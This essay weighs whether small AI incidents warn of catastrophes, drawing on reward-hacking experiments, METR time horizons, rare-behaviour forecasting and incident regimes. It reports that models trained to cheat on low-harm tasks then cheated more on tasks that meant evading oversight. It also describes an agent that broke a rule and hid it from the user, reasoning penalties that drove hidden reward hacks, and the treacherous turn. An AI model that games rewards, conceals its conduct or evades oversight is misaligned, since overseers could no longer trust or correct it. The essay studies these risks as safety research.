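Small failures are a better warning if they share causes with large ones, and one experiment suggests that some do. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training models to cheat only on tasks without oversight also raised how often they cheated when cheating required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%.

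This is more direct evidence of a common cause than the correlations from mines and building sites, because the experimenters changed the small failures and the large ones changed too. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned to do well at that type of task. The "serious harm" was also fictional, and a model that cheats in a story about patient safety might behave differently in a hospital.

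Past technologies also offer some support for the idea that smaller incidents would precede a catastrophe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) argues that people wrongly remember disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as freak accidents, when some people had known about the hazards and organisations had failed to act. For example, some staff at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine killed or injured several patients, but operators and regulators discounted the incidents because they trusted the design.

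Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is a disaster risk in itself. They think AI is much less novel than people who fear human extinction assume, and that harm comes from the whole system of people, companies and machines around a model.

The cases from other technologies are good evidence that organisations ignore warnings, but weaker evidence that warnings always precede disasters. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find somebody who was worried. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because an AI system, unlike a reactor valve, might behave better when it is being watched.

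### Why there might not be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with harmful goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops cooperating once they no longer can. He imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause occasional accidents. The accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion fits all the evidence until a system is capable enough to gain from misbehaving.

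In the example with three generations, such a system would make no attempts while its chance of success was 0.1% or 1%. It would wait until the chance was high, so the twenty failures would never happen.

Some models already adjust their behaviour to what observers can see. OpenAI has published reasoning from an experimental model in a hypothetical test whose instructions forbade it to write code. The model considered doing so anyway, but decided to obey because observers could see the code it ran. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the model identified the rule that applied and an acceptable way to refuse. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user.

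Both cases support Christiano more than Yudkowsky, at least for now. A treacherous turn can come without warning only if a model is already good at hiding its intentions when it first has any worth hiding. These models were bad at it and wrote their calculations where people could read them. If models try to conceal their behaviour before they are good at it, there should be a period of failed attempts, and we may be in it. However, the known cases would not include a model that concealed its behaviour well, because nobody would have noticed it.

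Misuse could also give little warning. An attacker who releases a pathogen that spreads between people might need to succeed only once, and the first serious attempt might work. Even if attackers fail at first, their failures give warning only if other people notice them. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, using a strain that was harmless to people. Neighbours complained about the smell, but outsiders took years to establish what had happened, and by then the cult had killed people with sarin gas.

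AI companies may be better placed than those neighbours, because a would-be attacker's questions pass through their servers. This doesn't help with models whose weights are public, since anyone can run them privately.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to catch more of these early signs. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. It would have to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in that argument, within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a company might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. If such a customer used the model to do this, even harmlessly as a hobby, the company would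 have to report it.

By this definition, an event can count as an incident even if nobody was in danger, so some catastrophes that would otherwise have come without warning would be preceded by a recorded incident. But the proposal works only for paths to disaster that the company thought to write claims about. The reactor models had the same limitation, since they left out fires and floods.

A third possibility is harm that builds up without distinct events. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as raising profits or reducing reported crime, and these goals gradually displace what people actually care about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even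 if no system seizes power.

The formula handles a gradual loss of human influence badly, because there are no events whose rates one could multiply. Incident databases have little to record either. If everyone's influence shrinks by 3% a year, no single day is newsworthy, but only about a fifth is left after 50 years. People could still detect the decline by tracking levels instead of events, such as the share of an organisation's decisions that a person can still overrule, but they might not act on such a slow change.

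So $\mu$ probably differs widely between kinds of catastrophe. It should be small for cyberattacks, because people and models attempt many of them and most fail or do limited damage. It could be most of the risk from a pandemic that one careful person starts, or from a model that conceals its aims well. A single estimate of how much warning to expect before an AI catastrophe would average over these cases and be of little use for any of them.

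### When the count falls but the behaviour doesn't

Even if many smaller incidents precede a catastrophe, it will come as a surprise if people stop noticing them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

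The shortcuts were reward hacks, and they didn't become rarer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a 26% increase in features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking. The hacks themselves may not have increased by the same amount.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
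| Hacks it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted words about hacking, which is what the 61% measures, would have reported a much larger improvement than the 10% they would have reported by counting only the hacks that the model mentioned.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it in any released model. But the penalty probably caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

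Anthropic has also made this mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means "chain of thought"), such training can hide misbehaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident. Later models could partly inherit the misleading reasoning if developers use an earlier model's reasoning to start training them. Redwood adds that the mistakes did limited damage to the claims in Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning to support them.

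If people detect a share $d$ of the incidents of some kind, they count $d\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. Halving either $d$ or $\lambda$ halves the count. Halving $\lambda$ also halves the risk, but halving $d$ probably increases it, because $p$ rises when people miss incidents they could have intervened in.

Christiano pointed out in 2019 that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be any medium-sized ones to alert everyone else. The failures that remain would be the ones the fixes missed. Developers should still fix small failures, but they could use some tests only for measurement, not training, so that a model doesn't learn to pass them.

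### How old incident rates go stale

An incident rate also reflects the systems that produced it, and AI systems change quickly. METR measures this change with a *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

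*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model can handle tasks about ten times as long as a similar model could a year earlier.

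This can change $p$ even if $\lambda$ stays the same. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network by mistake, and turning the break-in into serious damage would take a skilled person ten hours. A model with a 50-minute horizon would rarely manage it, while one with a 27-hour horizon probably could, yet the two break-ins might look identical in a database.

Suppose that $p$ rises in proportion to the time horizon and that incidents arrive at a steady rate. The average $p$ over the past two years would then be only about a fifth of today's value, and anyone still using that average a year from now would underestimate the risk nearly fiftyfold. Nobody has shown that $p$ rises this way, but a rate from 2024 is a poor guide to 2027 whether $p$ rises or falls. For some failures $p$ surely falls, since newer models are less likely, for example, to invent an airline's refund policy.

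Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of the same mistake in an older technology. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem needed little further scrutiny because it had performed well in the KC-46, a military tanker. The 737 MAX version worked differently in important ways, so the tanker's record, though genuine, didn't establish that it was safe. Boeing also didn't tell the pilots about the differences.

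The time horizon is a rough measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks was handled. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

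METR has also had to replace its tasks as they became too easy for newer models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Weeks later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to test the model properly. Cotra (2026) reports that estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and calls her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her forecast, but the new tasks are harder, so the two numbers aren't really comparable.

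Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, extrapolating METR's measure gives task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. This is a strong objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer is closer to METR's self-contained software tasks than to the messy work inside a company.

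### Forecasting behaviour that nobody has seen yet

Developers can avoid relying on old incidents by testing each new model and forecasting its rare failures before release. This is difficult because they typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and the public then sends it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to narrow this gap.

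Jones and colleagues measure how likely a model is to misbehave on each query, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. They can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, or estimate it by asking the same question many times. An ordinary test asks each question once and records whether the model misbehaved, so a model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 would probably pass, whereas this method measures the 1 in 10,000 chance that it complies.

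They then look at how the worst queries change as the sample grows. Let $q_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory limits the tail of a distribution to one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form known as the Gumbel, after a transformation of the probabilities, which gives

$$-\ln q_n = C\, n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the transformed values of the ten worst queries in the test, then extend the line to larger $n$.

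Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. As $n$ rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the number of zeros in the elicitation odds falls by a third, from six to four. According to the formula, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$.

| One query in | Powers of ten | Chance of misbehaviour on that query |
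|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked each of 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly not have seen the bad behaviour. But 100,000 queries from users would probably include one that produced it about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. They also fitted a lognormal distribution to all the test queries, which underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter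 more than overestimates here, because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In another set of tests, the researchers generated 100,000 descriptions of jobs that a company might give a model, such as assisting with sales or medicine. They then forecast how often these descriptions would lead the model to choose an answer that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the tests were multiple-choice, and a model that chooses such an answer might not act on it.

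With this method, a developer can estimate $\lambda$ for a kind of incident that has never happened, and so move it from $\mu$ into the sum. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion takes six. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers break the assumption when they adapt their questions to a model's refusals. Customers break it when they find harder uses for a model, which is the problem that spoiled ERRORQUAKE's forecasts. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would break it completely, because its elicitation probabilities would be low in every test, however large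 the sample. The method is therefore most reliable for ordinary misuse and least reliable for the treacherous turn.

### Estimating the danger of one incident

The formula still needs a value of $p$ for each kind of incident. For example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package of malicious code to a public software repository during a misconfigured test. Here $p$ is the probability that an event like this ends in a disaster, defined as a cyberattack that costs at least $1 billion.

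An analyst using the nuclear method would take as given that two safeguards failed (the test's isolation and the model's own judgment) and ask what else could have prevented a catastrophe. The ranges below are guesses meant to illustrate the calculation.

| Remaining barrier | Lowest chance that it fails | Highest chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes the package before many systems install it | 1% | 20% |
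| The code does little damage where it runs | 1% | 50% |
| The damage stays with the first victims | 1% | 20% |
| Defenders stop the attack before losses reach $1 billion | 1% | 10% |

The chance of disaster is 1 in 100 million if every barrier is as strong as the range in the table permits, and 1 in 500 if every barrier is as weak as it permits. These differ by a factor of 200,000. Under the thresholds that American regulators use for reactors, the upload would be a "significant" precursor at the higher figure, but the lower figure is a hundred times too small for it to count as a precursor at all. With ten such uploads a year, the expected rate would be between one disaster every 10 million years and one every 50 years.

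The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each failure rate is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the four are independent, the 90% interval for their product narrows to between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 12,000. The median is about 1 in 220,000. The mean, which is the figure to use in the formula, is higher, at about 1 in 50,000, because the few pessimistic combinations contribute most of the risk.

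Even that narrower range assumes that the barriers fail independently. Kroll and colleagues warn against multiplying failure probabilities that are merely assumed to be low, and then ignoring the risk because the product is tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the package is so well disguised that each barrier has only a 50% chance of holding. The table omits this scenario, but it alone would add about 1 in 1,600 to the probability that every barrier fails. That is some 30 times the average from the independent calculation, so this scenario would account for most of the total.

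Testing could narrow the range. People regularly upload malicious packages to public repositories, so researchers could measure how often someone removes them in time. If they found that this barrier fails 5% of the time, the range would run from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 2,000, which is still a factor of 10,000. Narrowing it further would require data on what models do inside systems they have wrongly entered, and on how attacks spread from one company to the next. Developers could collect some of this by running models in realistic copies of company networks, provided the copies really are cut off from the internet.

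For a loss of control, the table would be much harder to write. The barriers might be that people notice the model's behaviour, that they can still shut it down, and that it can't copy itself elsewhere. A model capable enough to defeat one of these might well defeat the others, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail. Analysts could test each barrier against today's models, but they would have to repeat the tests with every new one.
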